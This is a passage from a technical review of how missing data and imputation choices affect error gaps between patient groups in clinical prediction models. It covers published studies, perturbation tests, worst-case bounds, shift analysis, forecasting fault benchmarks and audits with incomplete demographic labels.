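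The gap also depends on what the auditor counts. Every patient in this example has at least one test during the 12 high hours, so the rule flags everyone at some point under all three fills, and the per-patient false negative rate is 0% in both groups. An audit of an early-warning system therefore has to measure both whether and when the alarm goes off.

The differences in testing found in intensive care are much smaller than twofold. Among laboratory tests, Shi and colleagues found the clearest racial difference for haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), with 2.75 tests on the first day for white patients and 2.49 for Black patients. If staff spaced the tests evenly, the carried-forward value would be about half an hour older on average for Black patients. That could matter for a measurement that changes within minutes, but probably not for haematocrit in most patients.

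The example also assumes that staff test on a fixed schedule. In practice they tend to repeat a test sooner when they expect the value to change, and Lipton and colleagues use this to justify carrying values forward. If group B has fewer tests because its patients are stable, its older values may be just as accurate. If staff pay less attention to group B, or the tests are harder for its patients to get, the older values will more often be wrong.

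### The best fill depends on the model

Lipton and colleagues tested zero-filling and carrying the last value forward, each with and without a mask, in models that predicted which of 128 diagnoses each child had. They used limits set by experts to scale each variable from 0 to 1, so a filled zero meant the lower limit rather than the average. The table compares logistic regression with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The AUC pools all 128 diagnoses, so even a model that predicts each diagnosis's overall frequency for every child scores 0.713.

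| Input | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Zeros and mask | 0.814 | 0.873 |
| Last value carried forward and mask | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Mask only | 0.793 | 0.841 |

Logistic regression did better with the last reading carried forward, and the LSTM did slightly better with zeros. An LSTM can retain the last real value itself, and an exact zero marks a missing reading. The LSTM might also learn to recognise exact repeats as carried-forward values, but a patient can have the same true reading twice in a row.

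Eight years later, a much larger study by Sun et al. (2024) at Duke University, *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, found a similar pattern. It used 105,198 hospital stays, divided into 12-hour bins, to predict whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Five routine blood tests were missing from about half of the bins, and seven others, including lactate, from about 90%. These gaps were informative, since 53% of patients who deteriorated had an arterial pH test at some point, compared with 12% of the others.

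Carrying the last value forward generally improved the AUC of logistic regression and an ordinary neural network, both of which treated each bin separately. The best method for both was to carry values forward and assume a normal result if there was no earlier one. Carrying forward lowered the AUC of an LSTM. The drop was statistically significant when the researchers sorted each result into "low", "normal", "high" or "unknown", but small and not significant when they filled gaps with normal or mean values.

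Sun and co-authors suggest that carrying values forward imposes a false pattern over time, which an LSTM then learns. The result for sorted values suggests another reason. If a patient has an earlier result, carrying it forward replaces the "unknown" label that showed nobody had ordered a new test, so the network loses some information about the staff's judgement.

*Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) also found that the timing of measurements is useful. It tested its model by removing one part at a time. Inputs that described timing, particularly how recent each measurement was, had the largest effect, while indicators of missing values and summary statistics of the laboratory results added smaller gains.

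### A comparison in paediatric intensive care

In 2025, Digitale and colleagues compared six ways of handling gaps, using data from 1,220 periods on a ventilator among 886 children in San Francisco. The main task was to predict whether a child would successfully come off the ventilator. Each record contained the current four-hour bin and the two before it.

Measuring imputation error requires known true values, so the researchers first filled the real gaps, mostly by linear interpolation, and treated the result as complete. They then deleted an average of 9.6%, 18.1% or 35.9% of the cells under five missingness mechanisms, creating 300 incomplete datasets. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean squared error compared with filling in the mean, with every variable divided by its standard deviation.

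| Method | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.41 |
| Random forest imputation | 0.33 |
| Penalised linear regression (LASSO) | 0.26 |
| Bayesian regression with matched real values | 0.22 |

The remaining method used boosted trees that accept missing values without a fill, so it had no imputation error to measure.

Carrying the last value forward also gave the best predictions in most comparisons, but by only 1.28% on average. With boosted trees, filling in the mean or leaving the gaps empty was almost as good for predicting whether patients would come off the ventilator successfully. Random forest imputation had a higher AUC than carrying forward except when the most data were missing. The amount of missing data mattered more than the missingness mechanism.

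The test somewhat favoured carrying forward, because interpolation makes neighbouring bins similar. Digitale and colleagues checked this by measuring error only on values that staff had recorded, and carrying forward and random forests still performed best. Carrying forward worked best for variables that change slowly, so it is a reasonable choice for frequent measurements in intensive care but a poor one for outpatient records, where visits can be months apart.

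The study did not report results by group, and its data could hardly have supported them. Only 67 of the children were Black, so a test set containing a quarter of the data would include about 17 Black children.

### Learned imputation and its errors by race

A neural network can also learn to fill gaps using the whole record. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Lab-MAE, a network for 100 common laboratory tests in MIMIC-IV. It trains by predicting a randomly hidden quarter of the inputs from the remaining values and their times. It isn't trained to predict values that were missing from the start, because there is no correct answer to compare with. On 100,000 test records, Lab-MAE had a lower error than XGBoost for 89 of the 100 tests.

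Part of this accuracy depends on later results. Lab-MAE explained 77% of the variance in the hidden values ($R^2 = 0.766$) when the record included a follow-up value of the same test, and 65% when it did not. For XGBoost, the figures were 74% and 61%. Because the two sets contain different records, the drop may partly reflect differences between patients with and without repeat tests. The lower figures are more relevant to live prediction, where later results are not yet available.

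The paper's abstract describes Lab-MAE's performance across demographic groups as equitable, but its results section reports that performance varies by race and by test. Among the 20 most common tests, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was higher for Black patients than for white patients on 18, by up to 24%. Black patients had the highest RMSE of the five racial groups on 11 tests. By $R^2$, however, Black and white patients each had the better result on 10 tests.

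| Test | RMSE, Black | RMSE, white | $R^2$, Black | $R^2$, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.261 | 0.224 | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| Potassium | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.689 | 0.649 |
| Sodium | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| Platelets | 42.0 | 39.6 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Haematocrit | 0.526 | 0.572 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

The measures disagree because $R^2$ divides the squared error by the group's own variance and subtracts the result from one. The figures imply that the variance of creatinine was about 1.8 times as high among Black patients. Lab-MAE's errors were larger for them in absolute terms but smaller relative to the wider spread. If a risk model uses a fixed creatinine cut-off, the absolute error better indicates how often an imputed value will fall on the wrong side.

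The figures have no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Restrepo and colleagues could measure errors only for tests that staff had run. Lab-MAE may be less accurate for patients who never had the test, and the size of that error could differ by race. They also did not test whether the imputed values changed a risk model's false negatives in any group.

### Imputation errors by sex

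In *Uncovering Algorithmic Fairness in Deep Learning–Based Imputation of Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Muniz, Lima and colleagues compared five neural imputation methods on the PhysioNet 2012 intensive-care records. They deleted a further 10% of values completely at random and measured the average absolute error of the imputed values.

The clearest difference between the sexes was in urine output. All five methods had larger errors for men, and the most accurate method, SAITS, had an error of 0.37 for men and 0.31 for women. Cholesterol had the opposite pattern, with SAITS errors of 0.83 for men and 1.35 for women, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. A single ranking of the methods by fairness to women or men would therefore hide opposite differences in different variables.

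Muniz and colleagues also measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every imputed value has the same error and approaches 1 if a few values account for nearly all the error. SAITS had an average error of 0.241 and a Gini coefficient of 0.615, while MRNN, the least accurate method, had 0.672 and 0.439. They conclude that accuracy and fairness conflict, but the coefficient compares individual values, not groups, and adding the same amount to every error lowers it even though every value becomes less accurate. MRNN's lower coefficient is therefore weak evidence that its errors are more equal between women and men. For urine output, its errors were 0.63 for men and 0.59 for women, both much higher than under SAITS.

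### Removing more data from some groups

In *Addressing the Challenge of Missing Medical Data in Healthcare Analytics*, Karankot, Marceau and colleagues (2024) used MIMIC-IV to test whether racial and ethnic groups with more missing data get less accurate predictions of how long they will stay in intensive care. They removed more values from the records of some groups, such as Black, Hispanic or Asian patients. When they removed data aggressively, the prediction error for the affected groups rose in 83% of the tests.

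This is direct evidence that extra gaps in one group's records can reduce accuracy for that group, but it doesn't measure how much of an existing difference between groups comes from gaps already in the data. The error measure was RMSE, which a few very long stays can dominate and which doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates. A hospital planning beds might care about both, but an underestimate is more likely to harm a patient by leading to an early discharge.

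None of the studies described here measured a group error gap for a model given zero-filled time series. Lipton and colleagues tested zero-filling but did not break down their results by group. The studies of Lab-MAE and the five neural methods compared groups only on imputation error. The evidence that zero-filling a time series can widen or reverse a group error gap therefore comes from worked examples and experiments on tabular data.

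## Testing whether a finding survives a change of inputs or fill

Published comparisons of fills often changed several things at once or left out error rates by group, so an auditor can't look up how much a particular gap depends on the fill and has to test it with the model and records at hand. A perturbation test changes the inputs in a controlled way and measures how errors and group gaps respond. Worst-case bounds and shift analysis show how different the unrecorded values would have to be to overturn a finding.

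### Changing one thing at a time

A basic perturbation test has five steps.

1. Freeze the model's weights, the cut-off, the constants that standardise the inputs, and the test records.
2. Score the records exactly as the system does in use. Save each person's score and decision, and calculate the error rates for each group.
3. Change one feature of the inputs and score the same people again.
4. If the change involves chance, such as deleting random values, repeat it with many random seeds. Use the same seeds for every fill.
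5. Report the change in overall error, in each group's error rates and in the gap, with intervals.

| What changes | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | Replace zeros with training means | Does the gap depend on the fill? |
| Removal rate | Delete a further 10%, 20% and 40% of recorded lactate values | Does the gap grow as records become sparser? |
| Mechanism | Delete the same number of values, but mostly low ones | Does it matter which values go missing? |
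| Affected group | Delete values from group B only, then from group A only | Do extra gaps harm both groups equally? |

If an auditor changes the fill and deletes values from group B in the same run, they cannot separate the two effects. Effects can also combine, so it makes sense to test a few realistic combinations after testing each change alone.

If staff mainly test patients who look ill, deleting recorded values shows how the system handles an ill patient whose result goes missing, but it gives little information about patients whom staff would never have tested.

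Because every run scores the same people, the auditor can compare decisions person by person, which gives narrower intervals. Suppose that 50 patients in group B died and the system missed 20 of them. After a change of fill, it misses 8 patients whom it had flagged and flags 2 whom it had missed, so the false negative rate rises from 40% to 52%. With $b$ new misses, $c$ new catches and $n$ deaths, the standard error of the change is

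$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

or 6.1 points here. Treating the two runs as separate samples of patients would give 9.9 points.

The two groups contain different people, so the squared standard error of the change in the gap is the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. If group A's rate did not change and had a standard error of 2 points, the gap widened by 12 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +25. More random seeds would hardly narrow this interval, because they average out the randomness in the deletions but do not add patients.

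### Refilling and retraining

An auditor can change the fill only in the test set, or also retrain the model with the new fill. Suppose a linear model has a missingness indicator and a weight of 0.5 on lactate, and its developers filled missing lactate values with 2. If the auditor refills the test set with 0, every untested patient's score falls by 1, and some patients drop below the cut-off. If the auditor also retrains the model with a fill of 0, the indicator's weight rises to compensate, and the scores return roughly to their old values.

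Refilling missing values without retraining tests the system already in use, for example before a software update that changes how it handles missing values. Retraining tests whether the developers would have produced a different group error gap if they had chosen another fill. Jeanselme and colleagues found their reversal by retraining, so both the fill and the model's weights changed.

To separate these effects, an auditor can train two models, each with a different fill, and test both models with both fills. Two of the four combinations use the same fill in training and testing, as a well-run deployment should. The other two measure the harm from a mismatch.

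Retraining can also change a model by chance. The auditor should therefore train several models with the original fill, measure how much the gap varies among them, and check whether the new fill changes the gap by more than that.

An auditor must also decide whether to keep the cut-off fixed, keep the share of flagged patients fixed, or retune the cut-off for each model. Karim, Pias and colleagues retuned it in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*. Their test, DiffImp, trains models to predict death in intensive care with and without race and gender as inputs, then compares results by subgroup. In MIMIC III, adding race reduced recall (the share of deaths that the model caught) by up to 41.9% among Asian patients. One model's cut-off ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across versions, so part of the change may come from the cut-off rather than from how the model used race. The subgroup was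 also small, with about 87 Asian patients in the test set, of whom about 11 died, based on the published shares.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who tries five fills learns only about those five. Worst-case bounds cover every value the missing inputs could have had. In the earlier laboratory example, a rule flags values of at least 2 and misses 10% of tested patients who have the condition. The test is missing for 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

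Among 100 people in group B with the condition, the rule misses 6 of the 60 with a result. If the other 40 were tested and all had high values, the rule would miss none of them, and the false negative rate would be 6%. If they all had low values, the rule would miss all 40, and the rate would be 46%. The same reasoning gives a range of 9% to 19% for group A.

The gap is smallest when group B has its lowest possible rate and group A its highest, and largest in the opposite case.

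| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, A | 9% | 19% |
| False negatives, B | 6% | 46% |
| B minus A | −13 points | +37 points |

The range includes 0, so without further assumptions we cannot tell from the records which group the rule would miss more often if everyone had the test. This uncertainty applies only to complete-data error. If the hospital fills missing tests with 0, the pipeline gap is 27 points, whatever the true values are.

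If a share $m$ of a group has no test and the rule misses a share $f$ of the rest, the group's complete-data false negative rate lies between $(1-m)f$ and $(1-m)f + m$. The range for the gap is as wide as the two groups' missing shares added together, here 50 points. A larger sample with the same missing shares would not narrow it. In a small sample, sampling error widens it further. If each group had 100 people with the condition, adding a 95% margin to each end would stretch the range to about −22 to +48 points.

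Trying different constants gives a much narrower range because, as shown earlier, every constant produces a gap of either −3 or +27 points. If the rule would miss the same share $q$ of untested patients in both groups, the gap is $-3 + 30q$ points, which stays in that range. The gap reaches +37 only if every untested patient with the condition has a high value in group A and a low one in group B.

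An auditor can narrow the bounds with an assumption, but some assumptions help very little. Suppose staff skip the test when patients look well, so the rule would miss at least as large a share of untested patients as of tested ones. The lower limit then rises to 10% in both groups, but the gap still ranges from −9 to +36.

With many inputs, the auditor has to find the highest and lowest score that each person could receive. In a linear model, this means setting each missing input to the end of its possible range that raises the score, then to the end that lowers it. Some people stay above the cut-off in both cases, some stay below it, and the rest could fall on either side. If 55 of 100 people who died are always flagged, 15 are never flagged, and 30 could be flagged or missed, the false negative rate lies between 15% and 45%.

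The range of possible values for each missing test has to come from medical knowledge, and wide ranges can leave the model's decision undetermined for nearly every patient. The bounds would probably be too wide to be useful for the MIMIC III model, which lacked about 26 of 67 tests per patient. For a neural network, even thousands of random fills can miss one that would change a decision, so testing random fills tends to give bounds that are too narrow.

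### Shifting the imputed values

Most of the possibilities inside worst-case bounds are far-fetched. Shift analysis instead starts from a reasonable imputation. The auditor adds the same amount to every imputed value, recalculates the gap, and repeats this with larger amounts until the conclusion changes.

In the laboratory example, suppose that values among tested patients with the condition follow a normal distribution in both groups, with 10% below the cut-off. If the auditor draws the missing values from this distribution, both groups have a false negative rate of 10%, so there is no gap. Because untested patients may have lower values, the auditor then shifts the drawn values downwards.

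| Imputed values lowered by | Untested patients missed | Gap, both groups shifted | Gap, only B shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 22% | +3.5 points | +4.7 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | +8.7 points | +11.6 points |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 59% | +14.6 points | +19.5 points |

The percentages in the second column apply only to the groups that the auditor shifts. If a gap of 10 points counts as serious, the finding of no serious gap no longer holds once the missing values are about 1.1 standard deviations lower in both groups, or 0.9 lower in group B alone. These shifts are called tipping points.

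Someone then has to judge whether such a shift is plausible. With 40% of values missing, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between a patient's value and whether staff recorded it. Doctors may have a view on whether their choice of patients to measure is that selective, and earlier results for the same patients may also help.

With multiple imputation, the auditor applies the same shift to every completed dataset and combines the results as usual. For a yes-or-no input, the auditor shifts the log-odds of a "yes". When several inputs have missing values, the shifts can be combined in many ways, so the auditor should choose a few combinations in advance and report them all. Otherwise, the auditor could easily pick a combination that makes the finding look secure.

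### How a protected attribute can distort a perturbation test

The tests so far compare each person with themselves. Sometimes an auditor has to compare records that have a fault with different records that don't, and the two sets may differ in other ways. Kausik Lakkaraju of the University of South Carolina and colleagues developed a rating method for this problem. *Rating Multi-Modal Time-Series Forecasting Models* (Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that forecast share prices, and *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness* (Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) extended it to larger pretrained models.

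Both papers use about a year of daily prices for six companies in technology, pharmaceuticals and finance. Each model receives 80 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. Every 80th value is faulty, so each input contains one fault. Both papers set the faulty value to zero in one test and halve it in another. The 2025 paper also replaces it with a null, which marks it as missing.

The protected attribute is the company or its industry, not a characteristic of people. It can confound the measured effect of a fault if it influences both how often the fault occurs and how large the errors are. Suppose a model's largest error is typically $40 for Meta and $4 for Pfizer, and a fault has no effect on it. If Meta supplies two thirds of the faulty series and one third of the clean ones, and Pfizer supplies the rest, the largest error averages $28 with the fault and $16 without it. The $12 difference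 comes entirely from the mix of companies, even though it looks like an effect of the fault.

Lakkaraju and colleagues deliberately created this kind of imbalance by sampling faulty series twice as often for a chosen company or industry. They then removed it with propensity score matching. This method uses logistic regression to estimate each series' probability of having the fault from its company or industry, then compares each faulty series with a clean one with a similar probability. In the invented example, comparing series from the same company would correctly give an effect of zero.

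An auditor who creates the fault doesn't need matching, because the same series is available with and without the fault. Matching is useful when the gaps occurred naturally, for example when comparing hospital patients who have a lactate result with patients who don't. It can adjust for recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones. In *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, Lakkaraju plans to add a sensitivity analysis that estimates how much hidden bias would overturn a result, an idea similar to a tipping point.

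### What the rating scores measure

The method uses three scores, all based on the largest error in each 20-day forecast.

- The weighted rejection score (WRS) compares errors between pairs of companies or industries. It adds points for each statistically significant difference, at confidence levels from 95% down to 60%.
- The average perturbation effect (APE) is the absolute difference in average error with and without the fault, after matching.
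- PIE % is the absolute difference between the APE before and after matching, multiplied by 100. It measures confounding.

The method then sorts the models by each score and divides them into three levels, so a model's rating depends on which other models are in the comparison.

Only the WRS compares groups, and it has serious weaknesses as a measure of a group gap. At the 60% confidence level, it would find a "significant" difference between two identical groups about 40% of the time. The errors are also in dollars, so a 5% error counts as $25 on a $500 share and $1.50 on a $30 share.

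A model's WRS can even improve because its errors become more erratic. With zeros in the data, the average error of ARIMA, a classical statistical forecaster, rose almost fivefold, yet its WRS improved from 5.9 to 2.6 across industries and from 2.6 to 0.6 between companies. This is probably because a few enormous errors increased the spread within each group, and a significance test divides the difference between groups by that spread.

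In the Meta and Pfizer example, matching changes the estimated effect by $12, so PIE % would be 1,200, which is not really a percentage. It is also unclear from the published values which attribute confounds more. The 2025 paper names company in one passage and industry in another, and some scores listed under industry in 2024 appear under company in 2025.

### A zero can cost more than a marked gap

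The forecasting results are more informative than the ratings. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), where lower is better. MASE divides a model's average error by that of a forecast that repeats the previous day's price.

| Model | Clean | One value set to 0 | One value halved | One value marked missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 3.79 | 18.36 | 8.24 | 3.79 |
| Chronos | 4.18 | 5.40 | 4.99 | 4.10 |
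| MOMENT | 9.03 | 9.32 | 9.15 | 9.03 |
| Gemini, numbers only | 4.64 | 6.13 | 4.74 | 4.64 |
| Gemini, numbers and chart | 10.37 | 5.65 | 5.59 | 5.39 |

Replacing one price in 80 with a null made almost no difference to most models' errors, but replacing it with a zero increased them. This is direct evidence that recording a missing value as zero can do more damage than losing the value. ARIMA's average error exaggerates the typical harm, because the standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 169. Its symmetric percentage error only about doubled.

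When given a chart, Gemini did better with each fault than with clean data. A fault is unlikely to help a forecaster this much, so chance variation in the model's answers may partly explain the improvement. Because the APE is an absolute value, this improvement would count as harm. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

In the 2024 paper, zeros also raised the error of two copies of one network by very different amounts, although the copies differed only in their training data. MASE rose from 3.68 to 5.30 for the copy trained on prices from 2000 to 2014, and from 3.89 to 11.18 for the copy trained on a smaller set from the pandemic years. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one version of a model will hold after retraining on new data.

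### Fault tests from 2026

Single zeros at regular intervals are simpler than most real faults. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that tests that add random noise or delete data at random miss the failures that matter most, such as sensors failing together during a winter storm, just as power demand changes.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such failures that tests 21 forecasters on six energy and weather datasets, with four types of fault at five levels of difficulty. Each forecaster predicts the same future from a clean history and from a faulty one. Two types of fault distort the readings, either by adding a brief shock to a series or by breaking the usual relationship between several series. Of the two more drastic types, one changes the trend and rhythm of the history and removes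 blocks of data around the change, and the other spreads a sensor fault to related series.

The table shows the mean squared error (MSE) of seven forecasters, averaged over all faults. The last column is the ratio of faulty to clean error, calculated within each dataset and then averaged.

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Faulty MSE | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
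| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555.2 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 272.3 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512.5 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |

With the two milder types of fault, the ranking of forecasters stayed almost the same as on clean data (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95). With the two drastic types, the ranking was almost unrelated to the one on clean data (0.03 and 0.06). All 884 cases in which a fault increased the error at least tenfold came from the drastic types.

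Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy on clean data and robustness. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure robustness. They rank models by the percentage increase in error, so if two models have the same error under faults, the one that was more accurate on clean data ranks as less robust.

The benchmark also does not isolate the effect of missing data. The fault that removes blocks of data also changes the remaining history, but forecasts are still scored against the original future values. Even the forecaster that only repeats the last value had a median increase in error of about 27,000% under this fault. The LSTM's increase was 9%, possibly because it responds only weakly to recent history, which may not be a useful form of robustness.

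*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting models against eight sensor faults, one at a time, on data about air quality, a wind turbine, a power transformer and road traffic. It reports each model's error on clean data, its error under its worst fault, and the ratio of the two. The traffic results show why the ratio isn't enough by itself. A forecaster that repeats the previous day's pattern had a ratio of only 1.21, but its error rose from an already high 1.27 to 1.54. PatchTST, a neural network, had a clean error of 0.45, and its error would have to grow to 3.4 times that to reach 1.54.

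The most harmful type of fault depended on the task. Noise and other distorted values did the most damage when models forecast a single quantity, such as air pollution. Stuck sensors and missing data did more damage when models forecast every series in the transformer and traffic data. The same models led on each measure across three random seeds.

These tests all corrupt the inputs but leave the underlying process unchanged. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they therefore can't show how a forecaster fails when that process changes. In a hospital, such a test can show how a model handles lost lactate results, but not how it handles a new disease that changes what lactate predicts.

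### Scattered gaps and blocks

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of missing data. They deleted between 10% and 75% of the history in 12 forecasting tasks, either at scattered points or in continuous blocks, and told the models which values were missing. The table shows each model's error as a multiple of its error on the original history, so 1.31 means 31% higher. The error measure, CRPS, compares the whole range of outcomes a model predicts with what happened.

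| Model and type of gap | 10% deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, scattered | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| t0-alpha, blocks | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Chronos-2, scattered | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Chronos-2, blocks | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| TiRex, scattered | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| TiRex, blocks | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Scattered gaps did more harm than contiguous ones in all 12 comparisons, which surprised Meyer and colleagues. They attribute this to the models reading a series in patches of consecutive values. t0-alpha uses patches of 32 values, so if 10% of values are missing at random points, only about 3% of patches are complete ($0.9^{32}$). If the same number of values are missing in one long block, about 90% of patches are complete.

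Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With 75% of values deleted at scattered points, the error on a series of COVID deaths rose to between 4.4 and 6.5 times its original level, while the error on frequent operational measurements barely increased.

The pattern of missing values could also matter for groups. If nurses occasionally skip readings in one ward and a monitor fails for hours in another, the two wards can have the same share of missing values but different increases in error. An auditor who deletes values should therefore copy both the share and the pattern of missing values in each group.

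### Measuring a group gap in a fault test

The three fault tests from 2026 measure only overall accuracy, and their data don't include error rates for groups of people. The WRS compares companies and industries, but it counts significant differences without measuring their size. DiffImp reports results by race and gender, but it changes the demographic inputs, not the missing values or fills. None of these tests measures how a change of fill affects the error gap between groups of people.

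An auditor can adapt any of the fault tests by calculating errors separately for each group, but comparing the groups by ratio can hide a widening gap. Suppose that deleting lactate results raises the false negative rate from 10% to 20% in group A and from 30% to 45% in group B. The rate doubles in group A and rises by only half in group B, so by the ratio the model is less robust for group A. But of every 100 patients with the condition, the model misses 15 more in group B and only 10 more in group A, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 25.

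## When group labels, outcomes or recent records are missing from the audit

The tests so far assume that the auditor knows everyone's group and outcome. A missing lactate result changes a patient's score, but the patient still counts towards their group's error rate. If the patient's race or survival is unknown, the score stays the same, but the auditor can't place the patient in the table of errors. The patient then drops out of the audit or, if someone guesses the missing label, may count in the wrong group or as the wrong kind of error.

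In the invented hospital, the model missed 20 of the 100 patients in group A who died and 20 of the 50 in group B. Suppose that staff fill in demographic forms while giving flagged patients extra care, so that among the group B patients who died, 25 of the 30 flagged patients have a group label but only 10 of the 20 missed patients do. The measured false negative rate in group B is then 10 of 35, or 29%, instead of 40%. If group A's labels are complete, the gap appears to be 9 points rather than 20, and no change to the model's inputs would correct this measurement error.

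### Complete records and the full population

Many auditors rely on complete-case analysis. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, worked out how misleading this can be. Their measure is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between two groups' average prediction errors. If $\Delta_T$ is the gap in the full population and $\hat\Delta_S$ is the gap among complete records, then with high probability

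$$|\Delta_T - \hat\Delta_S| \le d_A + d_B + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $d_A$ is the total variation distance between group A's complete records and all of group A, and $d_B$ is defined the same way for group B. This distance is the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The sampling error depends mainly on the number of complete records in the smaller group.

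Suppose group B has 500 younger and 500 older patients, and the model is wrong for 10% of the younger patients and 40% of the older, or 25% overall. Records are complete for 400 younger patients but only 200 older patients. If completeness depends only on age, the error rate among complete records is 120 of 600, or 20%. If group A has complete records and an error rate of 25%, the auditor reports a 5-point gap that doesn't exist. The bound allows an error of up to 17 points, even before sampling error, because younger patients make up 67% of complete records but 50% of the group.

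Reweighting can remove this bias. The auditor weights each complete record by 1 divided by its probability of being complete, so a younger patient counts as 1.25 people and an older one as 2.5. The 40 errors among younger patients become 50, the 80 among older patients become 200, and the error rate returns to 250 of 1,000, or 25%. This works if, within each age group, complete and incomplete records have the same error rate. If the model is instead wrong for 50% of the older patients with incomplete records, the true rate is 28%, but the weighted estimate is still 25%.

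In general, unweighted complete records give the right error gap in large samples when values are missing completely at random (MCAR). When values are missing at random (MAR), the auditor needs to weight the complete records using a correct model of which records are complete. When values are missing not at random (MNAR), the auditor can't estimate those weights without further assumptions.

Zhang and Long tested several sets of weights on COMPAS by erasing the outcome and one input from some records. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points.

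| Weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| True probabilities | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated by logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Estimated by a support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Logistic regression had the correct form for the MAR data and removed most of the avoidable error. The support vector machine made the estimate far worse than using no weights, perhaps because it gave a few records very large weights. A flexible classifier can be good at predicting which records are complete but poor at estimating the probability that a record is complete, which the weights require.

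The bound is often too wide to answer a question. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group and a true gap of about 13 points, the bound only narrowed the gap to between 0 and 25 points.

Reweighting also recovers only complete-data error. To measure pipeline error, an auditor who knows everyone's group and outcome can simply keep every record.

### Missing group labels

Organisations often lack group labels because they never asked, people declined to answer or the law restricts collection. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, describe the problem in European hiring. Data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity, religion and health data, and employers generally can't rely on candidates' consent because candidates may feel unable to refuse. In their system, an independent third party requests the data after candidates learn their results. The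 third party and the hiring platform then compute group statistics on encrypted data, without the platform seeing anyone's answers. People can still decline to answer, and He and colleagues warn that low trust can leave the sample small and biased.

Published audits often omit the source of their group labels. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of 87 fairness studies, found that 30% documented the source of their demographic data and 44% reported uncertainty for subgroup results.

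An auditor can still recover each group's false negative rate if, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the model flags labelled and unlabelled people equally often. If so, having far fewer labels for one group makes that group's estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the auditor calculates each rate within a group. The hospital example doesn't meet this condition because flagged patients were more likely to have a label.

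Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined how incomplete demographic data affects which model an audit recommends. Tomar used four prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, such as predicting income and employment. For each task, an automated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods meant to improve accuracy or fairness, then recommended one under each of four criteria. Tomar repeated this across 28 divisions of the data and five random seeds per task.

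Ten scenarios hid race and sex labels. In seven, a random 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 0% of people kept their labels. In the other three, labels were missing not at random (MNAR), with the largest combined race-and-sex group keeping 50%, 20% or 10% of its labels and every other group keeping a quarter of that share.

| Comparison with the complete-label audit | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
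| All ten scenarios | 37.3% |
| 80% of labels kept at random | 20.1% |
| 10% of labels kept at random | 42.2% |
| No labels kept | 60.2% |
| Complete labels, different seed | 53.8% |

Hiding some of the group labels changed the recommendation less often than simply rerunning the audit. With no group labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, but this is partly an artefact. Two of the fairness methods produce exactly the same model as the ordinary method when there are no labels, and a tie-break by name decides between them. Counting identical models once lowers the rate to 43.7%.

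Tomar hid labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models, and used all the true labels to measure gaps and choose between methods. A real auditor would lack labels for those steps too, so these figures don't show that missing labels are harmless in an audit. The rerun also drew different records, while the label-hiding scenarios used the same ones, so the 53.8% reflects the change in records as well as random variation in training.

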